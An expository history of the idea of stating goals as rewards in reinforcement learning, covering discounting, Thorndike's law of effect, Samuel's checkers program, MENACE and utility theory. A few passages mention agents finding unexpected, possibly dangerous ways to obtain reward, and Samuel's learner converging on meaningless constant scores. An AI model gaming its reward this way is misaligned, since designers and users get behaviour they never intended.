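# Goals as rewards: the history of an idea in artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning

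## What it means to state a goal as a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with systems that learn how to act from rewards. A reward is a single number that the system receives after each action, and the system adjusts its behaviour to make the total over time as large as it can. The reward is also the only statement of what the system is for. A designer who wants a robot to leave a maze must therefore choose a rule for giving positive and negative rewards under which the robot gets the largest total by leaving the maze.

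In the retrospective *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2019), one of the founders of the modern field, counts stating a goal as a reward among the earliest ideas for building an intelligent machine. Engineers still use it, most visibly to train the language models behind chatbots.

### The vocabulary

The usual terms come from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent is the part that learns and chooses. The environment is everything outside the agent that responds to it. At each time step, the agent observes the state, meaning the current situation, and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state.

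Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment. So does the calculation of the reward, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be free to redefine it. Other writers vary this convention. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of current methods, opens with a diagram in which the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with a goal. He moves the reward into the environment only when he defines the standard model.

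That standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The description of the state must therefore include everything about the past that still matters. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 each time the battery runs flat and the robot has to be rescued.

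A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each possible action. "Search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the can collector. To compare policies the designer needs a single figure for a whole stream of rewards, and that figure is the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum. With γ below 1, the return stays finite even if the task never ends. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Discounting also favours rewards that come soon. Murphy also interprets γ = 0.9 as a one-in-ten chance, at every step, that the interaction will stop.

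The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Many of the field's algorithms rely on it, and it lets a designer work out values backwards from the end of a task.

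### A corridor with three cells

For example, an agent might be in a row of three cells with an exit beyond the third. In each cell, it can move one cell right or stand still. The designer wants the agent to get out.

Suppose leaving earns +1, everything else earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The third cell is worth 1 under the policy "always step right", because the next step earns the reward. The second cell is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Waiting one turn in the first cell would multiply its value by 0.9 again, to about 0.73, so the agent does best by leaving as soon as possible.

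A designer could instead give a reward of −1 for every step, including the last, and drop the discount. The values are then −1 in the third cell, −2 in the second and −3 in the first. Here an idle turn also lowers the return, by 1.

If the reward for leaving is still +1 but there is no discount, every cell has a value of 1. An agent that stands still for ten thousand turns and then leaves collects as much reward as one that leaves at once.

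| Reward | γ | First cell | Second cell | Third cell | First cell, after ten idle turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for leaving | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.28 |
| −1 per step | 1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −13 |
| +1 for leaving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one exercise, Sutton and Barto ask why a robot that earns an undiscounted reward of +1 for escaping from a maze gets no better at escaping after a good deal of training. The robot's return is +1 however long it takes to escape, so it has no incentive to be quick. Murphy works through a very similar example with three cells in a row. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the cell beside the goal has any value, so an agent further back has no reason to move in either direction.

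Adding a constant to every reward can reverse the task. If we add 2 to every reward in the version that gives −1 per step, each step now brings +1. The agent then collects reward for as long as it stays inside, so its best policy is never to leave. In a task that has no end, adding c to every reward does no harm, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state and leaves their order unchanged. The corridor differs because the agent can decide how many rewards it will receive.

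The discounted reward for leaving and the undiscounted penalty per step both send the agent straight to the door, but they can lead to different choices when there is a risky shortcut. Suppose the agent can also jump from the first cell, which takes it outside at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise drops it into a pit forever. With +1 for leaving and γ = 0.9, the jump is worth 0.9 and the walk 0.81, so the agent jumps. With −1 per step and no discount, the agent walks, because the penalties in the pit would add up without limit. If the step penalty is also discounted, the penalties for staying in the pit forever total only 10. The jump is then worth −1.9 and the walk −2.71, so the agent jumps.

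Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, established a general result, motivated by robots that could fall down staircases or steep slopes. If some plan is certain to reach the goal, then giving an undiscounted penalty for each action guarantees that the best-scoring plan is also certain to reach it. Neither a discounted penalty for each action nor a discounted reward at the goal guarantees this. They argue that discounting makes an agent behave optimistically about uncertain outcomes. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designer meant by reaching the goal and on how much a lost robot costs.

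Two rewards with the same best policy can also differ in how hard they are to learn from. If an agent starts with all its estimates at zero and is rewarded only for reaching the exit, it receives only zeros until it gets there by chance. If each step instead brings a small negative reward, the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it tries new ones. Earlier work had concluded that an uninformed learner needs at least exponential time for such tasks unless its designer augments the learning method. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that penalizing each action or changing the starting estimates is enough to make the problem tractable.

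Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding an agent for signs of progress. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. In their view, the designer should use the reward to communicate what the agent should achieve, and put hints about how to achieve it elsewhere, such as in the agent's starting policy or value estimates.

### Evaluation and correction

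When the reward is −1 per step, the corridor agent receives −1 whether it steps right or stands still. It can find out which move is better only by trying both and comparing the total rewards that follow.

Supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers, uses more information than a reward provides. Each training example is labeled with the correct answer, and the system learns from the error, the mismatch between its output and the label. In the corridor, the label would be "right". This kind of error is a correction, because computing it requires knowing the correct output. Barto insists that a reward is an evaluation, not a correction, and that researchers have long confused the two because the phrase "trial and error" misuses the word "error".

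Barto uses the comparison of a film critic, who may rate a film poorly out of general dissatisfaction, without knowing what a better version would have been. The critic might not even have seen the film, and could judge it by its effect on people who had. This would be bad practice for a critic, but it is common in control, where someone can judge an arm movement without knowing anything about the nerve signals that produced it.

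Learning from evaluations is slower than learning from labelled examples, because the agent has to try a variety of actions and select among them by their consequences, whereas a labelled example gives the answer directly. But the designer can set a goal without knowing how to reach it, and the agent may discover a method that nobody had thought of. The agent can also find unexpected ways to make its environment deliver reward, and some of them may be dangerous. Barto illustrates this with King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for and then found that it worked on his food and his daughter.

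### Reward, utility and target state

Rewards are one of three common ways to write down a goal. The simplest is a target state, which describes a situation to reach or keep, such as "the agent is outside", without numbers. A utility assigns a number to each complete outcome so that preferred gambles have higher expected utility. Such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms. A utility for the corridor might assign 10 to leaving in three steps, 6 to leaving in twenty and 0 to ending in the pit. A reward assigns a number to each step, and these numbers are added to get the total.

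A target state divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that do not. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) objected that this gives an agent no basis for choosing between two plans that both succeed, and no guidance when no plan can succeed. Their example is a monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took, how good the bananas are and whether it slipped on a peel, and the monkey might well prefer some outcomes without bananas to some with them. Wellman and Doyle kept goals as a convenient approximation to a fuller set of preferences. They treated a goal as a condition that makes an outcome at least as good as it would otherwise have been, other things being equal.

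Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, made the relation exact. Let c be a complete history of how a plan P might turn out, with probability P(c|P), and let U(c) be its utility. The expected utility of the plan is

EU(P) = Σ U(c) · P(c|P),

summed over all histories. They asked when the plan most likely to reach the target state is also the plan with the highest expected utility. For plans in general, this holds only if U takes two values, a high one for every history that ends in the target state and a low one for every history that does not. Such a function cannot express that slightly late is better than never, that two library books out of three are worth bringing, or that fuel is expensive.

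Planning researchers nevertheless preferred target states for a long time. Haddawy and Hanks found that 55 of 67 papers with planning algorithms at three conferences between 1992 and 1996 defined success simply as reaching the goal. One reason was that a program can match a described target against the effects of the available actions and work backwards from it. A program given only a utility function can't do this, and in the worst case it has to construct complete plans and score them one by one.

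The return is a utility over histories, and Murphy points out that choosing a policy to maximise expected total reward is an instance of maximising expected utility. But the return is restricted to a sum of rewards for individual steps. If a designer wants the agent to visit every cell exactly once, the agent's current cell does not show whether it has done so. The designer must add a record of past visits to the state before a reward can depend on them.

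Translating a target state into a reward can change the goal, although it looks as easy as giving 1 in the target state and 0 elsewhere. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) give a version for goals that consist of several facts. The agent has an "exit" action and receives a fixed reward on exit for each goal fact that is then true, while a discount favours exiting sooner. They consider it obvious that this reproduces the original goal, but that holds only for a single fact. With two facts, each adds its own reward, so an agent with a steep discount may do better to exit with one fact true than to spend many steps on the other, even though the original goal requires both.

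Rani and colleagues also tested which form people handle better. Fifteen participants watched videos of simulated robots and vehicles and wrote down either a goal or a table of rewards that would produce the same behaviour. Most of the study's volunteers had never taken a course in AI. About 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the reward tables. The usual mistake with goals was to list facts that had been true only along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later puts it down. When the videos showed which facts had become false, people did about equally well with both forms, though only five people took part in that version. Participants in the main study found goals easier despite making more mistakes with them, and needed about 80% more time for the rewards. These were small, predictable tasks with six or seven facts each, so the result is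 weak evidence of how well people would specify rewards for anything complicated.

### The claim

The theory traced in this history holds that having a goal amounts to acting so as to maximise expected return, so any goal an agent could have can be expressed this way. Its best-known modern statement is the reward hypothesis. This is a stronger claim than that rewards are a convenient way to program a robot. The corridor example shows that translating even a two-word goal into a reward requires getting many things right.

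People who build AI systems have to make that translation daily. Murphy's chapter on reinforcement learning and language models describes rewards that come from human judgements, other models' judgements, or automatic checks on an answer. In each case somebody has to decide what earns a reward and when. The methods for doing this grew out of work in psychology, economics and control engineering, much of it aimed at quite different problems.

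## From the law of effect to the first machines that learned from reward, 1898–1963

In experiments published in 1898, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes, put food outside and timed their escapes. Depending on the box, the cat had to claw a loop, turn a button or press a lever to open the door, and the hardest box required three separate acts. The law of effect, which Thorndike drew from these experiments, became the model for the first machines that learned from reward.

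### The law of effect

A cat in its first box clawed, bit and squeezed at everything within reach, often for eight or ten minutes, and usually hit the catch by accident. Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911), which reprints his early experiments with later essays, gives one cat's times over 24 trials in the box with the loop. The first five were 160, 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds, and the last five were 10, 8, 6, 6 and 7 seconds. The useless movements gradually dropped out, until the cat clawed the loop almost as soon as it was inside.

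The act did not have to make sense as a way of opening a door. In one box, Thorndike let the cats out whenever they licked themselves, and they soon began to do so when he put them in. But the cat had to perform the act by chance before success could strengthen it. Five of the eight cats that tried the box with a thumb latch never learned to open it.

The law of effect generalises from these results. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change.

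Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. He needed this separate definition because the law of effect would be circular if "satisfying" meant "whatever strengthens a response". A satisfying state need not be good for the animal, and his examples included overeating and drunkenness.

Under the law of effect, a cat can learn to escape without having any idea of the open door. Thorndike denied that difficulty by itself tends to produce the act that ends it. The animal does whatever its nature and experience have led it to do in that situation, and relief strengthens the act that happened to bring it. Behaviour that looks aimed at escape is therefore the result of past satisfactions.

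Repetition alone could not explain this improvement. If practice were all that counted, a cat that clawed the wrong part of the box many times before finding the loop would get worse, because it would have practiced the wrong act more than the right one.

Delay weakened the effect. Thorndike expected a cat to learn quickly if the door opened one second after the cat turned the button, but almost certainly never to learn if the delay was five hundred seconds. He later changed his mind about punishment. In experiments where he told people whether their answers were right or wrong, he found that "wrong" discouraged an answer much less than "right" encouraged it. *After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999), a survey of Thorndike's later career, covers the relation of reward to punishment.

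### Hull's drives and secondary reinforcement

Thorndike's law leaves open what makes a state satisfying. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, proposed in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) that a response grows stronger when it reduces a drive, such as hunger or thirst. Hull wanted a theory he could use to make calculations. In his theory, each reinforced trial closes a fixed fraction of the gap between a habit's current strength and its upper limit. If the fraction is one tenth, the habit reaches 10% of its limit after one trial, 19% after two and about 65% after ten.

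The tendency to respond is the product of drive and habit strength. A well-fed rat may therefore ignore a lever it has thoroughly learned to press, because its drive is low.

Theories in which reward acts only on what has just happened could not easily explain how an animal learns the first turn of a long maze, since the food comes much later. Hull dealt with this partly through secondary reinforcement, in which a stimulus that regularly accompanies the reduction of a drive becomes able to strengthen responses itself. In experiments at Yale in the 1930s, chimpanzees worked for poker chips that they could put into a machine in exchange for grapes. In a maze, the sight of the last corridor can become reinforcing because food follows it, and the corridor before that can then become reinforcing too. Value spreads back from the exit of the three-cell corridor in the same way.

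Trainers could build long sequences of behaviour by reinforcing them one piece at a time. B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of the next generation, taught pigeons to play simple tunes on four-key pianos (Crair, 2025, *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*).

In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats would learn to run to a solution of saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no nourishment. The result did not contradict the law of effect, but it counted against Hull's account of reward as drive reduction.

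### Rats that learned without food

A more basic objection came from Edward Tolman's laboratory at Berkeley. In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment with hungry rats in a maze of fourteen units, each with a correct turn and a dead end. Each rat ran the maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on.

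For the first ten days, the third group performed much like the group that never got food. On the twelfth day, after a single rewarded run, its errors dropped abruptly to about the level of the rats that had been fed from the start. One meal could hardly have built up fourteen correct turns by small steps, so the rats had evidently learned a good deal about the maze while running it without food. Tolman called this latent learning. He later argued that rats form something like a map, which they use when there is something worth reaching.

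Defenders of reinforcement pointed out that the unfed rats had improved slightly. Perhaps being taken out of the maze was mildly rewarding, or running into a dead end was unpleasant. This could explain some learning before day eleven, but not why the learning stayed hidden. By 1952 Hull had revised the theory so that the size of a reward affected how vigorously an animal performed, but no longer how strong its habit became.

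The experiment is consistent with describing a goal as a reward, because an agent that knows the maze and tries to maximise reward would also change its route the day after food appeared. Tolman and Honzik showed that an animal can learn how its environment works without being rewarded for it. Most of the early machines could not learn this way, because their designers started from Thorndike's law.

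### Pleasure, pain and a mechanical mouse

Alan Turing's *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes a machine that starts with many gaps in its table of instructions. When the table gives no action for a situation, the machine picks one at random and writes it in as a tentative entry. Two signals from outside the machine act on the entries made since the last signal. Pain cancels them all, and pleasure, which serves as the reward, makes them all permanent.

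Suppose the machine has filled three gaps, two sensibly and one badly. The design has no way to tell the good entries from the bad one, so pain removes all three. If the bad choice happened to do no harm that time, pleasure makes all three permanent.

Turing tried out the scheme with pencil and paper but, as Barto notes, did little to develop it. His 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave a reason to doubt that reward and punishment would be enough. If a teacher can communicate only through them, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. Turing wrote that a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. He wanted to give the machine instructions in a symbolic language as well. The 1948 report was not published until 1968, so it had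 little chance to influence the machines that followed.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a maze-solving machine at Bell Laboratories around 1950. Its best-known version was a magnetic mouse called Theseus, which a motorised magnet pulled across a metal floor of 25 squares with movable walls. While exploring, the mouse tried the exits of each square in rotation until it found one without a wall. Relays stored the direction in which it had last left each square. Once the mouse touched the goal, the machine stopped exploring and followed the stored directions.

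These directions lead to the goal from every square the mouse has visited. If the mouse last left square A for square B, it must have last left B later, unless B was the goal. Following the directions therefore takes the mouse through squares in the order it last left them, so it cannot loop. The route may not be the shortest. The closest thing to a reward in Theseus was the electrical contact at the goal, which changed only the mode of operation. Theseus had already stored the directions during exploration, without any reward.

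According to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Of Mice, Men, and Machines* (2024), many computer scientists regard Theseus as the first example of artificial intelligence. It is a marginal example of learning from reward, because it had a target state but no way to rank two routes that both reached it.

### Networks that learned from a button

In 1951 Marvin Minsky, then a graduate student, and Dean Edmonds built a machine that came closer to the law of effect. Its roughly forty components were made from vacuum tubes, motors and surplus aircraft parts. Minsky called them SNARCs, for Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators, a name now used for the whole machine. Each worked like an adjustable connection between nerve cells. A knob set the probability that an incoming signal would pass through, and a capacitor held a trace of whether one had passed recently.

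The network steered an imaginary rat through a maze, and lights showed the rat's position. When the rat did well, the operator pressed a button, which served as the reward. Motors then turned the knobs of the components whose capacitors still held a charge from recent activity, making those components more likely to pass a signal next time. Because the charge faded, a good decision made early in a long run might get no credit.

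Minsky developed the theory of such networks in his 1954 Princeton doctoral thesis. Barto cites the thesis in *A Rewarding Line of Work*, an article in Communications of the ACM, as a reminder that reinforcement learning existed long before he and Sutton began working on it.

Also in 1954, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated a network of this kind on a digital computer. The network consisted of randomly connected units that fired when their input was strong enough. Farley and Clark presented a pattern and checked whether the activity of the output units had moved in the desired direction. If it had, the program strengthened the connections that had just contributed to firing, and if not, it weakened them. The program thus adjusted the weights of individual connections using a reward based on the output as a whole.

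Near the end of their paper, Farley and Clark wrote that they hoped such systems would learn to classify and generalise. Barto recounts that their second paper, in 1955, was entirely about classifying patterns, a task in which a program can learn from corrections. He gives this change as an example of the confusion between correction and evaluation, and as one reason research on learning from reward largely disappeared from the field.

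### Samuel's checkers program

The main exception came from Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had been writing checkers programs in his spare time since the early 1950s. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he mentioned networks that learn by reward and punishment but set them aside as far too small to be practical. He recalled in a footnote that someone had compared the digital computer to a flatworm's nervous system, and added that extending the comparison to Farley and Clark's random networks would be unfair to the worm. He preferred to give the machine a structure suited to one task and let it learn the details.

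Checkers has a definite goal, which is to leave the opponent without a legal move. But Samuel calculated that searching every line of play would take about 10²¹ centuries. His program looked a few moves ahead and then had to judge positions in which nobody had won yet. It did this with a formula that he called the scoring polynomial:

score(s) = P(s) + w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + w₁₆f₁₆(s)

Here s is a position on the board and P(s) measures the program's advantage in pieces, with kings and ordinary men valued in the ratio 3 to 2. Each f measures another feature, such as control of the centre, and its weight w sets how much that feature counts. In the main learning experiments, the program chose sixteen features from a list of thirty-eight and set their weights and signs itself.

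To choose a move, the program applied the formula at the end of each line it had explored and worked backwards. Suppose it has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent's replies lead to scores of +7 or −5. After the second, they lead to +3 or +2. The program assumes the opponent will pick the reply with the lower score, so the moves are worth −5 and +2, and it chooses the second. The +2 becomes the backed-up score of the current position. At about the same time, Richard Bellman was developing dynamic programming, a general method of planning based on a related backward calculation.

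The backed-up score is usually more reliable than the formula's immediate score because it takes several further moves into account, so Samuel used it to correct the formula. The program saved the score it had given the position at its previous turn and subtracted it from the backed-up score at the current turn to get a value he called delta. If the earlier score was −1 and the backed-up score is now +2, delta is +3, which means the earlier score was too low. The features that had contributed positively to the earlier score should have had more weight, and those that had contributed negatively should have had less.

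The program made these changes indirectly, by keeping a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of delta. The feature with the highest correlation got the largest weight, and the others got weights that were smaller by powers of two. A feature with a third of the leading correlation, for instance, got an eighth of the leading weight. A feature that repeatedly had the lowest correlation went to the bottom of a reserve list, and the next feature on that list took its place.

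### Why the piece advantage could not change

Samuel's method for adjusting the weights contains no reward. Delta is the difference between the saved score and the backed-up score, both of which the program computes itself, so the method pushes successive scores towards agreement whether or not they relate to winning. In a footnote, Samuel recognises this as a logical fallacy in his argument. The program might settle on a quantity that never varies, such as the number of squares on the board. Every position would then score 64, delta would always be zero, and the program would stop adjusting its weights even though it played no better than chance.

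The method searches for a scoring function V such that V(s) = V(s′), where s′ is a later position in good play. Any constant V satisfies this equation. If a reward R arrives between the two positions, the equation becomes V(s) = R + V(s′), which a constant V does not satisfy wherever R is nonzero. A reward for winning would have tied the scores to the result of the game.

Samuel instead kept the piece advantage in the formula, with a weight the program could not change. Because capturing a man now changed the score, the program could no longer settle on the same score for every position. He described the sign of this term as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task. When he reversed it, the program played give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning could only make it better at that game.

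The device is weaker than a reward for winning. An adjustable feature that rises and falls with the number of pieces could in principle acquire a weight that cancels the fixed term, making the score nearly constant again. Piece advantage is also only a substitute for winning, although a good one in checkers. The program tested separately for positions where one side could not move.

Game results did have some influence. During self-play, a learning version called Alpha faced a version called Beta, whose formula stayed fixed during each game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set the weight of the leading feature in Alpha's formula to zero. Samuel meant this to move the program away from formulas that no small change could improve. It could also have moved the program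 away from a formula whose scores agreed with one another but had little to do with winning.

With two kings against one, nearly every position is winning, so a program that looks ahead and finds a win down every path may keep moving forever without winning. The problem resembles the corridor, where an agent with an undiscounted reward has no reason to leave promptly. Samuel slightly reduced the size of a score for each move the program passed it back, so that quick wins looked better than slow ones and quick losses looked worse. This has the same effect as a discount factor, and several of his early attempts at learning failed because they lacked it.

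### What the program learned

In the first series of 28 games against Beta, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It played very poorly at the start, and the ranking of its leading features kept changing. During games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs found it tricky but beatable, and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. After Samuel made changes to steady the learning, Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6 in a second series. He cautioned that the two results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's improvements for some of the games.

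These are scores against earlier versions of the same program, so the opinions of human players are better evidence of its strength. They support Samuel's claim that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer after eight to ten hours of play, but not the legend that the machine had mastered checkers. After the first 28 games, the program still could not win with two kings against one in a corner. Eight years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported a much stronger program that still could not outplay the masters.

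Between the two series, Samuel corrected one fault in how the program assigned credit. Because the program ignored small values of delta, it tended to adjust its weights only when something spectacular happened. It therefore credited the position just before a multiple jump instead of the quieter moves that had prepared the jump. Samuel had the program keep an earlier position until the accumulated delta was large enough to count, and then adjust the weights for that position. He admitted that this might now send the credit too far back, and that nobody had a precise way to assign it.

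Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, later put the comparison of successive predictions on a firmer footing by including the reward.

### A learning machine made of matchboxes

In 1961 Donald Michie, a British scientist who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, built MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. It had about 300 matchboxes, one for each position the first player could meet in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), counting rotations and reflections as the same position. Each box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a square. To make a move, Michie found the box for the current position, shook it and let one bead roll to the front.

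At the end of a game, he rewarded or punished every box used in it. For a win, he returned the bead drawn from each box and added three more of the same colour. For a draw, he returned the bead and added one more. For a loss, he kept the bead. These net changes of +3, +1 and −1 beads directly altered the probability of each move. MENACE had no scoring formula and did not look ahead.

Michie started the boxes for the machine's first turn with four beads for each possible move, those for its second turn with three, those for its third with two and those for its fourth with one. The fifth turn needed no box because only one square was left.

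In one possible game, MENACE opens in the centre and the opponent takes a corner. The first box offers three different moves (corner, side or centre) with four beads each, so the chance of playing the centre is 4/12 before the game and 7/15 after a win. The second box offers four different moves with three beads each. If the remaining positions have no symmetry, the third box offers five moves and the fourth offers three. The chance of repeating the move played in each box then changes as follows.

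| MENACE's turn | Beads per move at the start | Chance before the game | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Second | 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Third | 2 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |

A single loss removes MENACE's last move for good but makes its opening move only slightly less likely. This makes sense in noughts and crosses, because if the opponent wins immediately after MENACE's fourth move, that move failed to prevent the win. The opening may still have been sound, and it takes many more games to tell. When a box ran out of beads, MENACE resigned, which is reasonable if every move from that position has led to defeat.

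Michie played 220 games against MENACE. It lost often at first, then learned to draw. When he tried unsound openings to break the run of draws, it learned to beat those, and by the end it was winning most of the games. MENACE could improve even without winning because it earned a bead for a draw, which is the best possible result against a careful opponent.

The method suits a game with a few hundred positions and at most four real decisions. What MENACE learned in one box did not carry over to any other, however similar the positions were. Checkers would have required far too many boxes to build, and most would never have been used twice.

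### Minsky's credit-assignment problem

By 1961 Minsky had come to see assigning credit as a basic obstacle for all such systems. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) divides the new field into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, and its section on learning calls this obstacle the credit-assignment problem. A game of chess or checkers has a clear criterion of success, since the player wins or loses, but each result depends on many decisions. After a win, the machine must determine how much credit each decision deserves.

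Samuel's games averaged 34 moves a side. A result of win, draw or loss carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, which is less than a twentieth of a bit for each move, and less still for each decision if the choices the program makes inside its search are counted. Minsky quotes Allen Newell, a pioneer of chess programs, who doubted that the result of a whole game contained enough information for a machine to learn anything in a reasonable time. Newell proposed breaking the problem into subgoals and reinforcing each one when the machine achieved it.

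Minsky favoured this too, together with training on a series of increasingly difficult problems. He also took up the psychologists' idea of secondary reinforcement. A machine that learned which events tend to precede reward could treat those events as signs of success and reinforce its own decisions before any reward came. Samuel's program already did part of this, because it changed its weights in the middle of a game when the backed-up score improved, but its programmer still had to tell it that pieces were worth having.

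## Utility theory and dynamic programming, 1944–1962

Most of the mathematics of reward comes from economists and applied mathematicians who were not trying to build learning machines. The economists wanted to know when a single number can represent what somebody wants. The applied mathematicians, who worked on control and planning, wanted to find the best sequence of actions, given such numbers and a complete description of how the world responds.

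### Measuring utility with gambles

By the 1930s many economists had given up on measuring utility. They could observe that a person preferred tea to coffee and coffee to milk, but not by how much, so any three numbers in the right order would represent those preferences equally well. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, explains that this threatened the idea of maximising expected utility, because an average weighted by probabilities is meaningless if the numbers represent only an order.

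In their 1944 book on the theory of games, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between gambles can reveal the relative strength of a person's preferences, not just their order. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and we offer her either a cup of coffee or a fair coin toss between tea and milk. If she takes the coffee, its utility must be closer to that of tea than to that of milk. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had made the same observation in 1926.

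In its modern form, the theory starts from four axioms about preferences between gambles. The examples in the table use an apple, a banana and some chocolate, like those in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022).

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, you prefer one or are indifferent. | You can rank an apple against a banana, or like them equally. |
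| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C. | If you prefer chocolate to an apple and an apple to a banana, you prefer chocolate to a banana. |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, leaves your preference unchanged. | If you prefer an apple to a banana, you prefer "heads an apple, tails chocolate" to "heads a banana, tails chocolate". |
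| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | At some probability, you are indifferent between an apple for certain and a gamble on chocolate or a banana. |

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility,

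EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …,

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. The function is unique up to its scale and zero point. Replacing u with au + b, for any positive a and any b, leaves every preference as it was, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the order of temperatures and the ratios between their differences as they were.

The proof shows how to construct the utilities. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) works through an example with four outcomes, but the corridor from the beginning of this history needs only three. The best outcome, leaving in three steps, is assigned a utility of 1, and the worst, ending in the pit, a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some probability p at which the designer is indifferent between leaving in twenty steps for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability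 p and the pit otherwise. If p is 0.6, leaving in twenty steps has a utility of 0.6. Multiplying all three utilities by ten gives the 10, 6 and 0 used earlier.

Independence then lets us replace any outcome in a gamble with an equally good gamble. For example, an even chance of leaving in three steps or in twenty becomes a gamble between the best outcome and the pit when we replace "twenty steps" with its equivalent. The probability of the best outcome is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. We can reduce every gamble to a single probability of the best outcome in this way, and that probability is the gamble's expected utility.

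### Objections to the axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither rank two alternatives nor call them equally good. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that some philosophers consider incomparable. In 1962 Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without the completeness axiom, which rules out incomparable alternatives.

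Independence caused more trouble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it explicitly, which according to Fishburn and Wakker (1995) led to great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud pointed out in 1952 that it followed from the way they had set up their theory. A sensible-looking instruction can also easily violate it. Suppose a designer wants the fastest plan whose risk of the pit is at most 5%. She prefers a fast plan with a 4% risk to a slow plan with none. Now suppose a coin toss will decide between the plan she chooses and a third plan with an 8% risk. The overall risk is 6% with the fast plan, which breaks her limit, and 4% with the slow plan. She now prefers the slow plan, which violates independence, so no utility function represents her instruction.

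The continuity axiom rules out infinitely bad outcomes. A designer who would not accept even the smallest risk of the pit for a quicker exit has no break-even probability. The undiscounted penalty per step in the corridor produces this preference, but only by giving the pit a value of minus infinity, which is not a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

The agent doesn't need to calculate anything. The numbers describe preferences it already has, so the theorem doesn't determine what anyone should want. The utility function also assigns one number to each complete outcome, whereas a reinforcement learning agent receives a reward at every step.

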